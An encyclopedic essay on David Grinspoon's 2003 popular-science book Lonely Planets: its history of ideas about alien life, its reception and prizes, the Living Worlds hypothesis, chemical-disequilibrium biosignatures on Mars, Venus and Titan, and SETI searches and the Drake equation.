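# David Grinspoon's Lonely Planets: The Natural Philosophy of Alien Life (2003)

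## The book, its method and its reception

*Lonely Planets: The Natural Philosophy of Alien Life* is a popular science book by the American planetary scientist David Grinspoon about whether life exists beyond Earth and how anyone could find out. Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the hardback on 7 November 2003, according to Kirkus Reviews. It ran to 440 pages and cost $25.95, according to Publishers Weekly (2003), and a paperback followed in 2004. In the preface, Grinspoon jokes that a book of everything humans know about alien life would contain one word, "nothing", and that he has managed to add another 150,000.

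Grinspoon was then 43 and a principal scientist at the Southwest Research Institute in Boulder, Colorado. He also taught at the University of Colorado and advised NASA on what to explore. He specialised in Venus, the subject of his first book, *Venus Revealed* (1997), and particularly in how its volcanoes and climate may have affected each other. He returned to that interest in the central hypothesis of *Lonely Planets*, that lasting life is found on planets with lasting geological and atmospheric activity.

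He had also grown up around the subject. The astronomer Carl Sagan, later the best-known populariser of science in the United States, was a close friend of Grinspoon's parents. In an interview with Owens (2014), *Carl Sagan, Imagination, Science, and Mentorship*, Grinspoon recalled knowing him as "Uncle Carl" from the age of about six. As a student he spent summers in Sagan's laboratory at Cornell, which tried to reproduce the conditions in which life might have begun, and Sagan later sent detailed comments on his doctoral thesis. Some of Grinspoon's professors at the University of Arizona complained that he had picked up Sagan's habit of simplifying a problem to get a quick answer. Grinspoon defended himself by saying that there is an art to knowing when a rough treatment is good enough, and much of *Lonely Planets* depends on that art.

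The book has three parts: History, Science and Belief. Grinspoon's website collects two dozen reviews and endorsements on a page titled *Praise for Lonely Planets*, and they agree closely about what the three parts contain.

The History section follows opinion about other worlds from the Epicureans of ancient Greece, through Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo, to the space probes of the late twentieth century. It aims to show how people's ideas of aliens changed as the people themselves changed.

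The part titled "Science" begins at the Big Bang and continues through the birth of planets, the origin of life and the rise of animals. Lynn Yarris, in the *San Jose Mercury News*, quotes Grinspoon as saying he starts this early because judging the universe's capacity to produce life elsewhere requires some understanding of how life began here. He then surveys the places in the solar system that might host life and argues against the Rare Earth hypothesis, Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's claim that complex life needs an unusual set of Earth-like conditions.

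The part titled "Belief" covers the search for alien radio signals, then UFOs, and ends with a chapter on what Grinspoon calls "astrotheology" and speculation about immortal civilisations.

### Aliens in the image of their time

Grinspoon dates popular science writing about alien life to 1686, when the French writer Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle published *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, a dialogue between a philosopher and a marquise. Nobody then had evidence of life on other planets, but Copernicus had made the Earth one planet among several, which allowed people to reason by analogy. If the Earth had people, other planets might too, and if the stars were suns, they might have planets of their own. Thomas Boutell, reviewing *Lonely Planets* for the technology site Slashdot on 5 January 2004, reports that Grinspoon ties the end of the Earth-centred universe to a centuries-long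 craze for intelligent beings on every world.

These beings tended to look like the people who imagined them. Kilian Melloy, in the web magazine *Wigglefish*, relays Grinspoon's remark that Enlightenment writers pictured men and women in the fashions of polite European society. But Fontenelle's book also discusses the birth and death of stars, as Chris Winter's web review points out, and creatures tough enough to live in places that would kill most animals. Biologists now call such organisms extremophiles and collect them from hot springs and deep rock.

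Two centuries later the American astronomer Percival Lowell mapped straight lines on Mars and took them for canals. He supposed that an old civilisation had dug them to carry water from the polar caps across a drying planet. On Earth, the Suez Canal had opened in 1869 and work had since started on Panama, so a great canal was the kind of thing an advanced society built. The lines were an illusion, because the eye tends to join up faint, scattered markings. Astronomers still took the dark patches of Mars for vegetation until the 1960s, according to the reviewer for *Science* (12 March 2004). Then in 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft sent back pictures of a barren surface, and for about thirty years the study of alien life was barely respectable.

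Scientific interest in alien life recovered in the 1990s. Astronomers found planets around other stars and signs of an ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, and one group reported possible fossil bacteria in a meteorite from Mars. In 1998 NASA launched its Astrobiology Institute, which funded the scientific study of life in the universe and gave it a new name. Grinspoon had a stake in this revival but is wary of it. His preface includes the speech that such a book is "supposed to start" with, about a scientific revolution and a discovery that could come any day, and then drops it. He wants to place this excitement in the same history as earlier excitement about alien life. In 2003, people had no more direct knowledge of alien life than Fontenelle did.

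A belief about alien life can suit its time and still be true. Fontenelle's readers had no evidence of planets around other stars, yet those planets existed. But this history is a reason to be less confident in such beliefs. Fontenelle's contemporaries and Lowell's felt that the science of their day pointed to inhabited worlds, but they drew most of the details from their own time and place. Melloy applied the same point to Grinspoon, predicting that in thirty or fifty years readers would find it instructive to look for the unnoticed biases in *Lonely Planets*.

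### Reasoning from one example

Grinspoon sets out his method in the preface, which *Astrobiology Magazine* ran as an article on 1 December 2003. He starts from the fact that only one planet is known to have life. Every organism studied so far belongs to a single family, with carbon chemistry, water as the solvent and nucleic acids for genes. An astronomer can test a theory about stars against millions of them, but a biologist with a theory about life in general has only one case, and cannot tell which of its features any life must have and which are accidents of local history. Athena Andreadis, a cell biologist who reviewed *Lonely Planets* for the SETI League, a group that supports the search for alien signals, describes this as not knowing what is universal and what is parochial. DNA may be everywhere on Earth because nothing else works as well, or because all life here descends from one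 early ancestor that happened to use it.

The single case of Earth is also a poor guide to how common life is. People can only ask the question on a planet where life arose, so they would be on a living world whether the galaxy had a billion such worlds or just this one.

The next difficulty is that a rigorous definition of life would have to cover living things that nobody has encountered. Yet a search needs some definition, because engineers have to build an instrument to detect something in particular. Grinspoon told Owens that the solution is to work with provisional definitions while remembering that they are provisional. More generally, according to the preface, the field cannot proceed without assumptions "based more on pragmatism than evidence".

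Water is the standard example. Space agencies look for life where there is or once was liquid water, which in the solar system mostly means Mars and Europa. Leslie Mullen, who interviewed Grinspoon for *The Search For Life* (2003), summarised his view to him as being that the claim "life needs water" comes from practical necessity, not scientific deduction. Many researchers accept that life without water is possible, but they leave it out because it might be too strange for them to recognise. That is a good reason to look near water first, but it is not evidence that dry worlds are lifeless. If the search found nothing on Mars or Europa, this would count only against life of the kind the instruments could detect.

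Grinspoon wants to guard against treating an assumption as a finding just because everyone in a field works with it every day. He calls his book natural philosophy, the name for the study of nature before science and philosophy separated, and uses the term for an attitude in which researchers keep themselves honest by "frequently questioning the framework of assumptions" they use. He does this largely by trying out alternatives. In the preface he asks whether a world could have intelligent plants for rulers and whether some planets could suit life much better than the Earth does, and he answers "Sure. Why not?" He isn't predicting either, but anyone who takes the questions seriously has to say what they mean by intelligence or a habitable planet. He told Owens that serious science fiction had helped him for the same reason, since its writers had already asked whether life could exist as a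 gas or a plasma, or run so slowly that humans would miss it.

Grinspoon also uses "natural philosophy" in a second sense. In Fontenelle's day, the field was not divided into separate disciplines, and it drew no sharp line between studying the universe and looking for spiritual meaning in it. Grinspoon would like to bring some of that back. Part of his reason is practical, because astrobiology needs astronomers and biologists to work together, and they have little history of doing so. But he also says that science cannot yet fully address some important aspects of the subject, and he means to discuss them anyway. Admitting such questions makes his natural philosophy less strict as a method, even though it also involves questioning every assumption, which makes it stricter.

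The book's looser side appears mostly in the last part. Grinspoon warns in the preface that he will make statements there that he "cannot rigorously justify" but which seem true to him, and that he will rely on "scientifically informed intuition", which he calls an inexact tool. He openly gives himself licence to do this, and jokes that by then readers will have learned to respect his authority as a scientist and won't notice him crawling out along unsupported limbs.

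The joke describes a real risk, because expert intuition is most reliable when experts can learn from their mistakes. A geologist who guesses wrong about what lies under a hill finds out when the drill goes in. Nobody has ever had a guess about alien civilisations corrected, so Grinspoon's training gives his hunches about them much less support than it gives his views on Venus. With the warning, readers at least know where to trust him less, and the reviewer for *Science* thought he made it quite clear where the science stopped. John Rummel, in the journal *Astrobiology*, went further, suggesting that the emphasis on the difference between science and natural philosophy might be the book's most important contribution. Rummel was then NASA's planetary protection officer, responsible for keeping spacecraft from carrying microbes between worlds.

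### Reviews and a prize

Reviewers liked the book, and many compared it to Sagan's *Cosmic Connection* (1973). Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and called it the best look at the subject since Sagan's book. Yarris, a self-declared Sagan fan, thought it was better than Sagan's. The reviewer for *Science* called it a "masterful synthesis" but thought its optimism about aliens sometimes read like wishful thinking by someone who had watched too much *Star Trek*. Frank Drake, who made the first modern radio search for alien signals in 1960 and devised the equation discussed in the book's last part, reviewed it in *Astronomy*. He praised the balance of its science in a field full of personal agendas and recommended the book even to professionals.

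Most of these texts are available as copies on Grinspoon's site, under a heading that presents them as praise. The copies appear faithful, since the Kirkus and Slashdot reviews match the versions still available from their original publishers, and the site includes several unflattering passages. But Grinspoon chose the reviews, and his selection does not include the most critical specialist review, by Andreadis. Drake and Rummel were also prominent in the field that Grinspoon celebrates in the book.

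Several reviewers complained about the tone. Grinspoon uses slang, song lyrics and many joking footnotes. Andreadis found the footnotes weak and the humility contrived. Louis Friedman, in *The Planetary Report* (September/October 2004), said the breezy style sometimes became flippant, which was fine for readers who shared Grinspoon's opinions. The reviewer for *Tech Central Station*, who apparently did not share them, objected to a swipe at "Flat Earthers and Republican senators". Drake called the writing superb but thought the slang might trouble older readers.

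The book also won the 2004 PEN Center USA Literary Award for Research Nonfiction. PEN Center USA was separate from the New York-based PEN American Center, and PEN America's list of its own 2004 awards does not include *Lonely Planets*. PEN Center USA gave its prizes to writers living west of the Mississippi, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *PEN Fetes 10th Award Recipients*, so Grinspoon, who lived in Boulder, was eligible. The research nonfiction category also appears in Writers Write's *PEN USA Announces 2006 Literary Awards Winners* (2006), which lists Adam Hochschild as the winner.

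There is less independent evidence that Grinspoon won the PEN Center USA award. The clearest statement is in a 2006 press release that SpaceNews carried, in a passage from the Denver Museum of Nature & Science, his employer by then. The same release announced that the planetary scientists' division of the American Astronomical Society had given him its Carl Sagan Medal for public communication, and the society's citation calls *Lonely Planets* "prize-winning". There is no particular reason to doubt the PEN award, but a 2004 winners' list from PEN Center USA would be better evidence.

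Reviewers caught few factual slips for a book of this range. Rummel reported one obvious error on a first reading. Grinspoon writes that Wolf Vishniac, a microbiologist who worked on ways to detect life on Mars, froze to death in Antarctica, but Vishniac died in a fall in the Asgard Mountains in 1973. *Tech Central Station* noted that the book repeatedly misspells the name of the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in a discussion of scepticism. Winter found enough small mistakes to fill an errata page but thought the number normal.

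A more damaging flaw, which Boutell and Andreadis both noticed, is that the book promotes RNA as the likely forerunner of DNA without explaining what RNA is. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA that can both store genetic information and speed up reactions, which is why many biologists think it came first. A newcomer who doesn't know this can't see why the idea is attractive.

Andreadis's larger objections concern the method. She defends ordinary science against Grinspoon's complaint that it is hostile to bold ideas. She argues that peer review works well as quality control and that scolding scientists in public helps politicians who want to cut their funding. She also says that he avoids defining either life or intelligence, with the usual excuse that "We'll know it when we see it". Grinspoon has a fair answer on definitions, since his whole argument is that one example is not enough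 for a final definition. But by that reasoning he should still offer a provisional definition, or at least a provisional sign of life, specific enough to turn out wrong.

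## Why Grinspoon expects life only on active planets

*Lonely Planets* contains one idea specific enough to be proved wrong, which Grinspoon calls the Living Worlds hypothesis. It holds that planets with lasting geological and atmospheric activity are the most likely to have life, and that life that lasts will pervade its planet. The argument below comes from his own explanations in interviews in 2003 and 2005 and in a later book.

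### From a supply of energy to a living planet

In *The Search For Life*, Grinspoon told Mullen that any life, whatever its chemistry, would probably need a supply of energy, a steady supply of nutrients and some stability in its surroundings. He thinks planets that stay active for billions of years are the most likely to provide all three.

He said he looked for these universals in thermodynamics and complexity theory, the study of how order can arise by itself in systems with many interacting parts. Andreadis objected that the book presents the biologist Stuart Kauffman's version of complexity theory without question, though nobody has proved it. Her objection is fair, but life needs energy and raw materials whether or not Kauffman is right. Grinspoon would need something like Kauffman's theory only for the stronger claim that a planet with enough energy flowing through it tends to produce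 life.

On Earth much of the supply comes from plate tectonics, the slow movement of the slabs that make up the planet's outer shell. Steve Nadis describes how this works in Nautilus' *Why Aliens and Volcanoes Go Together* (2014). Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain to form a weak acid, which eats away at rock. The products wash into the sea, where tiny organisms build them into limestone shells that pile up on the sea floor. Where one plate slides under another, some of this sediment sinks, heats up and gives off carbon dioxide, which volcanoes return to the air. The cycle also roughly regulates Earth's temperature. When the planet warms, more rain falls, which removes more carbon dioxide and cools it. When the planet cools, rain removes less carbon dioxide, so the gas from volcanoes builds up until the planet warms again.

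Other planets may stay habitable without plate tectonics. Boyd (2018), in *Life beyond Earth*, reported a January 2018 study in which the geophysicist Adrian Lenardic and colleagues showed how such planets could keep their water. This challenges Grinspoon's later, narrower claim more than his original one. In 2003 he required only continuous geological activity, and Lenardic also thinks a planet's internal energy matters for life. By 2016 Grinspoon was suggesting that life may have failed to establish itself permanently on Mars for lack of plate tectonics.

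Grinspoon next argues that life changes the planet that supports it. He builds on the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. They proposed that life and its planet form one system that helps to regulate its own conditions, including the temperature, the oxygen in the air and the saltiness of the sea. Grinspoon's *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), in an extract published by Nautilus, gives the example of oxygen. Photosynthesis put it into the air, sunlight turned some of it into ozone, and the ozone blocked enough ultraviolet light for life to move onto land.

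The weak reading of Gaia is that life and the planet affect each other deeply, which Andreadis accepts and few scientists would now dispute. The strong reading is that life's effects tend to keep the planet fit for life. Grinspoon needs something close to the strong reading, but the evidence for it is mixed. He himself says that life almost made Earth uninhabitable when oxygen first built up in the air.

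Life may help to keep a planet geologically active as well as depend on that activity. Nadis reports a 2013 simulation by Dennis Höning, Tilman Spohn and colleagues in which organisms speed up the breakdown of rock, the extra sediment carries water down into the mantle, and the water makes mantle rock softer and easier to melt. Continents covered about 40% of the simulated Earth with life and perhaps as little as 3% of the one without it. This result can't be checked directly, because there is no lifeless Earth to observe.

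Grinspoon predicts that once people know of many worlds with life and many without, the ones with life will all turn out to be active. He doesn't treat activity as evidence of life, and told Mullen (2005), in *The Living Worlds Hypothesis*, that an active surface is not a "bio-indicator". Nobody can check his prediction yet because only one inhabited planet is known.

The last step in Grinspoon's argument is that long-lived life must be present throughout its planet. He told Mullen (2003), in *Lonely Planets and Rare Earths*, that he suspects life can survive for billions of years only if it has become part of its planet's chemical and climatic cycles and helps stabilize them. If so, old life will permeate its planet rather than survive in scattered pockets on a mostly dead one. In the 2016 extract he compares young life to a campfire, which is easy to light and easy to lose until it burns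 hot enough to draw in its own air. After that it is very hard to put out. Life can therefore begin on a planet, even more than once, and still die out.

This seems the weakest step in the argument. Life on the surface depends on the climate, so it might well need to keep the climate stable. Microbes a kilometre down in rock are much less exposed. Gonçalves, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Updated View on Titan's Habitability*, point to water-filled cracks deep under Finland and its neighbours, where fermenting microbes live on ancient organic carbon and take geological ages to replace themselves. Those microbes live on a thoroughly inhabited planet, so they don't refute Grinspoon, but they show how little a community needs to keep going. A similar community might outlast the surface life of a dying planet.

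Grinspoon writes that his Living Worlds hypothesis would be false if traces of methane on Mars turned out to come from pockets of life on an otherwise dead world.

### Gases that should have reacted away

Grinspoon uses a test that Lovelock proposed in 1965 to tell from a distance whether life pervades a planet. The test looks for chemical disequilibrium in the atmosphere, meaning a mixture of gases that would react away unless something kept replenishing them. Earth's air is about a fifth oxygen and contains under two parts per million of methane. Oxygen destroys methane, turning it into carbon dioxide and water, so something must keep producing both gases. Plants and microbes release the oxygen, and other microbes release much of the methane. The test suits Grinspoon, who doubts that all life must resemble ours, because it assumes nothing about the organisms' biochemistry.

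Lovelock had no good way to measure how far an atmosphere was from equilibrium. Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2015), in *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*, provided one. They used the Gibbs free energy, G, which is lowest when a mixture at fixed temperature and pressure has finished reacting. Their measure is the difference

Φ = G(observed mixture) − G(same atoms at equilibrium),

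in joules per mole of atmosphere. It gives the chemical energy that a planet has left unused.

The results complicated the simple version of the test. When only gases are counted, Earth is not unusual, and Mars is further from equilibrium. Earth stands out only when the calculation includes the ocean. *Inferring Chemical Disequilibrium Biosignatures for Proterozoic Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2023) gives 2,326 joules per mole for Earth's air and sea together, about 136 for Mars and well below 1 for Venus. Most of Earth's total comes from nitrogen, oxygen and liquid water, which would be more stable as nitrate dissolved in the sea. Oxygen and methane contribute little energy, but they are still a good clue because methane disappears so fast that its presence requires a large and continuous source.

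Sunlight and volcanoes keep every atmosphere somewhat out of equilibrium. So anyone searching for life also has to know what a lifeless planet with the same sunlight and rocks would look like.

### Mars, Venus and Io

Grinspoon told Mullen in 2003, "I do think that Mars today is dead," because its air has no large quantities of gases grossly out of equilibrium and its interior shows a striking lack of activity. *When life went global* quotes a passage of *Lonely Planets* in which he calls the new wave of interest in life on Mars "highly questionable". He also told Mullen that any such theory was an educated hunch, and that "your guess is as good as mine".

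The first reason needs correcting, since Mars has the largest disequilibrium in the solar system after Earth, but the correction mostly supports his view. Sunlight splits carbon dioxide and water in the thin Martian air, leaving carbon monoxide, hydrogen and oxygen. Microbes on Earth live on carbon monoxide and hydrogen with fairly simple chemistry, but on Mars these gases go unused. Sholes, Krissansen-Totton and Catling (2018), in *A Maximum Subsurface Biomass on Mars from Untapped Free Energy*, used this to work out how much life there could be. They added simulated microbes that consumed the two gases to a computer model of the Martian atmosphere, then raised the rate of consumption until the model no longer matched the measured air. The upper limit was about 10²⁷ cells, or 200 million tonnes, which is between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the life on Earth.

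That rules out a Martian biosphere on anything like Earth's scale, as Grinspoon expected, but not small pockets of life. The limit covers only the top few kilometres of crust, where gas can move between the rock and the air. Sealed water further down could hold life that exchanges no gas with the atmosphere. Even 200 million tonnes of microbes on Mars would refute his view that life exists only on active planets.

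The methane on Mars that Grinspoon named as a possible refutation of his view has become less convincing. Sholes and colleagues noted that the Curiosity rover found bursts of methane only in some direct measurements and never with a more sensitive method, which suggests a measurement problem.

Mars probably had water, a thick atmosphere and volcanoes when life was starting on Earth, and Grinspoon thinks life may have begun there and failed to last. He told Mullen that Mars could be a better place than Earth to look for very early fossils, because geology has destroyed less of its old surface. In September 2025 Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an ancient mudstone drilled by the Perseverance rover holds organic carbon alongside iron minerals that microbes often help to form on Earth. They called this a potential biosignature, but reactions without life might also explain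 it. Even a confirmed trace of life in the mudstone would not contradict the Living Worlds hypothesis, because the rock is billions of years old and only life on Mars now would contradict it.

Grinspoon judges Venus less harshly. Its surface is hot enough to melt lead, but some of its clouds have mild temperatures, even though their droplets are sulphuric acid. He argued in *Venus Revealed* that the planet's vigorous cycles make some kind of life possible, and Andreadis was persuaded by his reasons for considering the atmosphere as a possible home for life.

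This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on Mars. If Mars's chemistry counts against life, Venus's should count against it more, since its atmosphere is much closer to equilibrium. Grinspoon could reply that the calculation treats the whole atmosphere at surface conditions and is little help in judging the clouds. But life confined to a cloud layer, with hardly any effect on the rest of the planet, would be the kind of isolated pocket that he says cannot last. In 2020 Jane Greaves and colleagues reported finding phosphine, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from life and industry, in the clouds, but other astronomers dispute that the signal is real. Some years before that report, Grinspoon gave a talk called "Venus and Mars as Failed Biospheres", an idea that fits his hypothesis better than life in the clouds does.

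Jupiter's moon Io is also a candidate if activity is what matters. Jupiter's gravity flexes and heats it, and it has more eruptions than any other body in the solar system. However, Io has almost no water and only a trace of atmosphere. In 2005, Grinspoon included a liquid of some kind in his list of life's basic requirements. On Io that would probably be an underground sulphur compound, so Io is a candidate only if life can do without water.

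### Something to eat on Titan

Grinspoon thinks life might have a basis other than carbon and water. Some people rule this out because nobody can think of a better one, but nobody thought up carbon-based life either. He told Mullen that these people are like someone who finds a beautiful watch, knows nothing about watchmaking and concludes that this must be the only way to make one.

Grinspoon applied this idea to Titan, Saturn's largest moon, which has a thick atmosphere of nitrogen and methane, a surface at about −179 °C, and rain, rivers and lakes of liquid methane and ethane. The Cassini spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004, and its Huygens probe landed on Titan in January 2005. In *Biologically Enhanced Energy and Carbon Cycling on Titan?*, Schulze-Makuch and Grinspoon (2005) asked what an organism there could live on.

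Their answer was acetylene, the gas in welding torches. Ultraviolet light breaks up methane high in Titan's atmosphere and turns some of it into acetylene, which freezes and falls to the ground. There an organism could combine it with hydrogen from the air:

C₂H₂ + 3H₂ → 2CH₄

The reaction releases energy and regenerates methane. This would also explain why Titan still has plenty of methane, even though sunlight should destroy it in about ten million years.

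Schulze-Makuch and Grinspoon put the energy at 107.7 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions and about 100 on Titan. McKay (2015), in *Titan as the Abode of Life*, gives 334 kilojoules per mole of acetylene for the same reaction. Standard chemical tables give a little over 300 at room temperature, so McKay's figure looks right. The lower figure is close to the energy per mole of hydrogen, which may explain the difference. Either would be enough for a microbe, since methane-producing microbes on Earth can grow on about 40.

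Schulze-Makuch and Grinspoon calculated that if organisms made all of Titan's methane and lived in the top metre of the ground, each cubic metre would hold about 4 × 10¹³ of them, a density typical of slightly poor environments on Earth. They also suggested that waste heat from these organisms might melt ice and help to keep Titan's surface young, like a small-scale Gaia. Their numbers don't support this on a global scale. The spare heat comes to 5.2 × 10¹³ kilojoules a year, or roughly 0.02 milliwatts per square metre across the whole moon, while they estimate the heat from Titan's interior at 4 to 6 milliwatts per square metre, at least 200 times as much. Organisms might still melt, in the paper's words, "their own little watering holes" where acetylene had built up.

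The paper ends with eight things to look for:

- large, complex organic molecules
- a preference for one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule
- an excess of the lighter isotopes of elements such as carbon
- cells or other enclosed compartments
- plenty of oxygen-bearing compounds, which would be odd in Titan's air
- waste products of metabolism
- possible building blocks for a genetic code
- shapes or minerals of the kind that organisms leave behind

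No single item would prove the presence of life, but the authors thought that most of them together would point to it. Andreadis wanted this kind of provisional definition from the book. The definition relies on what we know of life on Earth, which was hard to avoid.

*Formation, Habitability, and Detection of Extrasolar Moons* (2014) calls a biological origin for Titan's methane unlikely, citing Huygens measurements that show no excess of light carbon over the usual inorganic standard. The methane's carbon had initially looked light enough to be biological.

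Then in 2010 two results looked like possible signs of organisms feeding on Titan. Darrell Strobel calculated, in *Molecular hydrogen in Titan's atmosphere*, that hydrogen was flowing down through the air and disappearing at the surface. A team under Roger Clark looked for acetylene on the ground with Cassini's infrared instrument and found none. McKay and Heather Smith had proposed in 2005 that missing hydrogen could be a sign of life on Titan. Grinspoon told Science News, in *Missing chemicals on Titan could signal life*, that the reaction between hydrogen and acetylene could supply enough energy "to drive a biosphere". Mark Allen, who led a NASA team on Titan, thought a chemical explanation without life was more likely, according to JPL's *What is Consuming Hydrogen and Acetylene on Titan?* (2010). He suggested that minerals might speed up the reaction, or that sunlight and cosmic rays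 might turn acetylene into something else before it reached the ground.

Both clues have since weakened. In 2016 another team reported in *Acetylene on Titan's Surface* that the same Cassini instrument did show acetylene in three areas near the equator, though there is still less than expected. Lunine (2026) presented a preliminary model in *The Physical and Chemical Life Cycle of Acetylene on Titan's Surface*. In the model, wind and flowing methane disturb the solid acetylene and turn it into benzene or long chains, while some evaporates and moves to the poles over about 100,000 years. The hydrogen may never have been missing, because a 2022 reanalysis by Strobel, cited by Gonçalves and colleagues, suggests that the flow came from an instrument calibration error.

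They also consider life in Titan's liquid methane unlikely. At such low temperatures, a reaction that takes microseconds on Earth could take years, and large molecules barely dissolve. Life in liquid water is a better prospect, but later findings about Titan's water are mixed. The 2005 paper relied on early signs of widespread ice volcanoes, most of which are now doubtful. In 2025 Flavio Petricca and colleagues argued that Titan has no global ocean under its ice, only slush with pockets of meltwater. The pockets could hold as much water as Earth's oceans and concentrate nutrients. But the heat that melts them depends on Titan's orbit being elliptical, and the orbit should become circular within 30 to 65 million years. Grinspoon's hypothesis requires activity that lasts for billions of years, so present activity on Titan may be little evidence that the moon qualifies.

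NASA's Dragonfly, a flying lander due to launch in 2028 and reach Titan in 2034, will measure hydrogen at different heights, which should settle whether any is disappearing into the ground.

### Was Earth lucky from the start?

Grinspoon also uses the Living Worlds hypothesis to answer Ward and Brownlee, who argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that microbes may be common but that complex life needs several Earth-like conditions that few planets will have. Grinspoon told Mullen that their argument puts "the cart before the horse". Earth has oxygen and an ozone layer because life made them, so a planet has to support life before it can be Earth-like.

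This is a good reply about oxygen and ozone, but it can't work for conditions that existed before life, such as the planet's size, its distance from the Sun, its initial water or its large moon. If complex life needs a rare combination of those conditions, it will be rare however much organisms improve their planets afterwards. Grinspoon acknowledges this problem when he asks whether Earth had rare initial conditions that helped life to begin, and answers "We don't know."

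Some later work supports his view. Live Science's *Alien life could be turning harsh planets into paradises* describes a proposal for a "Gaian habitable zone", wider than the usual band of orbits where a planet can have liquid water on its surface. On a planet slightly too hot or too cold, life might change the atmosphere enough to make the planet comfortable, but it would first have to start there in the harsh conditions.

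Grinspoon also jokes that thinkers on every inhabited world will write a book called "Rare" followed by the name of their planet. They will look back at the strange history that produced them and wrongly conclude that only a planet just like theirs could have done it. He is right that any detailed history looks unlikely afterwards, and that we can't infer from this how many other histories would have led to complex life, but nor can we infer from it that the number is large.

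Grinspoon's later views are closer to Ward and Brownlee's than the joke suggests. In the 2016 extract he writes that Venus, Earth and Mars seem to have started out alike, and that what is "really rare and unusual about Earth" is that good conditions lasted for billions of years. He adds that this may not have been only luck, because life may have helped to maintain those conditions. But if life began on all three planets, it didn't help enough to keep conditions good on Venus and Mars.

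## Searching for signals and guessing how aliens behave

In 2003 no telescope could examine the air of a rocky planet around another star for signs of life, but radio telescopes could already detect a strong transmitter at that distance. Grinspoon opens the last part of *Lonely Planets* with the search for such transmitters, known as SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). Anyone who listens for a signal has to assume that aliens exist and that they behave in a particular way.

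### Listening for a transmitter

Most SETI searches look for radio energy in a very narrow band of frequencies, often only a few hertz wide. Stars and gas clouds spread their radio energy over a far wider range, so a narrow spike suggests a machine, though usually a human one such as a satellite or a phone. To rule that out, astronomers point the telescope at a star, then away, then back, and keep only the signals that disappear when it points away. Some groups look for brief laser flashes instead.

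Drake's search in 1960 covered two nearby stars. By 2003, according to Scientific American's *Five Billion Years of Solitude*, the SETI Institute in California had secured $25 million from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen to build a new array of radio dishes. Volunteers around the world were also running SETI@home, a screensaver that used their computers to sift radio data. Friedman, who ran the Planetary Society, thought Grinspoon covered SETI well but complained that he never mentions the society, which had supported more searches than anyone else.

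In August 1977, Ohio State University's Big Ear telescope recorded the most famous candidate signal, a strong, narrowband one from the direction of Sagittarius. The astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" beside it on the printout. It lasted 72 seconds, which is how long a fixed point in the sky took to drift through the telescope's beam, so the source was probably far away. But Big Ear had two beams that swept the same spot about three minutes apart, and only one picked up the signal.

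In the book, Grinspoon calls the signal "consistent with an alien technological source". Mullen asked how he could know, with no alien source to compare it to. He replied that he meant only that it was unexplained and nothing showed it to be a false alarm. "Perhaps it was leakage from some alien radio conversation," he added. Later searches of the same region found nothing, and he said science can't do much with a signal that doesn't repeat. That's fair, but by that standard almost any unexplained signal from deep space is consistent with aliens.

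In 2017 Antonio Paris attributed the Wow! signal to hydrogen around a passing comet, but other astronomers rejected this because comets don't emit nearly so strongly at that frequency. In 2024 Abel Méndez and colleagues suggested that a burst from a magnetar, a dead star with an extreme magnetic field, had made a cold cloud of hydrogen flare up. They had found much fainter signals from such clouds in old data from the Arecibo telescope. Nobody has seen a cloud flare as brightly as their idea requires, so the signal remains unexplained.

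Grinspoon recognizes that people can easily mistake an unknown natural process for technology. In *Higher Concepts and Advanced Aliens*, he reminded Mullen (2003) that Kepler took the Moon's round craters for cities because he thought they were too regular to be natural. When astronomers first detected the steady pulses of spinning neutron stars, some wondered whether the pulses were messages.

Searches have grown much larger since 2003. The largest is Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded project that began in 2015. In 2020 its astronomers, led by Danny Price, reported that they had examined 1,327 nearby stars and found no alien signal. They would have detected a transmitter as powerful as Arecibo's planetary radar, but only if it was pointing at Earth while they were observing. In 2019 the project also recorded a promising signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star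 to the Sun, which Sofia Sheikh and colleagues later traced to human interference. In 2023 Peter Ma and colleagues used machine learning on data from 820 stars and found eight interesting signals, none of which reappeared when the stars were observed again.

No search has found a confirmed signal, but this is weak evidence of how many transmitters there are. In 2018 Jason Wright and colleagues estimated how much of the possible range of directions, frequencies, signal strengths and times radio searches had covered. They found that the fraction was similar to the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool compared with Earth's oceans.

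### What the Drake equation can calculate

Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as a way to organise a meeting about whether searching was worthwhile. It gives N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that can be detected now:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
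- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that produce signals others could detect.
- L is the average number of years for which they remain detectable.

Grinspoon told Mullen that nobody could yet do a practical calculation with it, because most of the numbers were too poorly known. He valued it as a "framework for our thought experiments" that lets people see what follows from different assumptions.

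Mullen suggested using only known values. About 5 percent of stars were then known to have planets, each might have one habitable planet, and human radio technology had lasted about 100 years. Grinspoon replied that the answer would be "one", meaning us, and called this "way too pessimistic" because it takes a lack of evidence for something as evidence that it doesn't exist.

If the galaxy forms two stars a year, Mullen's values in the Drake equation give 2 × 0.05 × 1 × 100, or ten, multiplied by fl, fi and fc. The answer is ten only if every suitable planet produces a species with radio, and far below one if few do. Grinspoon's "one" is the number of known civilisations, not a result of the equation. He is right that this is no estimate for the galaxy, but that doesn't mean the real number is higher.

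Grinspoon was also right to distrust the 5 percent figure for fp, the fraction of stars with planets. In 2003 astronomers found planets mainly by measuring how the planets' gravity moved their stars, which works best for heavy planets in close orbits. Grinspoon said that almost all stars might have planets and expected the figure to be settled within a couple of decades. In 2012 Arnaud Cassan and colleagues used a method that also detects planets in wide orbits, and estimated that the galaxy has at least one planet per star on average. Astronomers now put fp close to 1.

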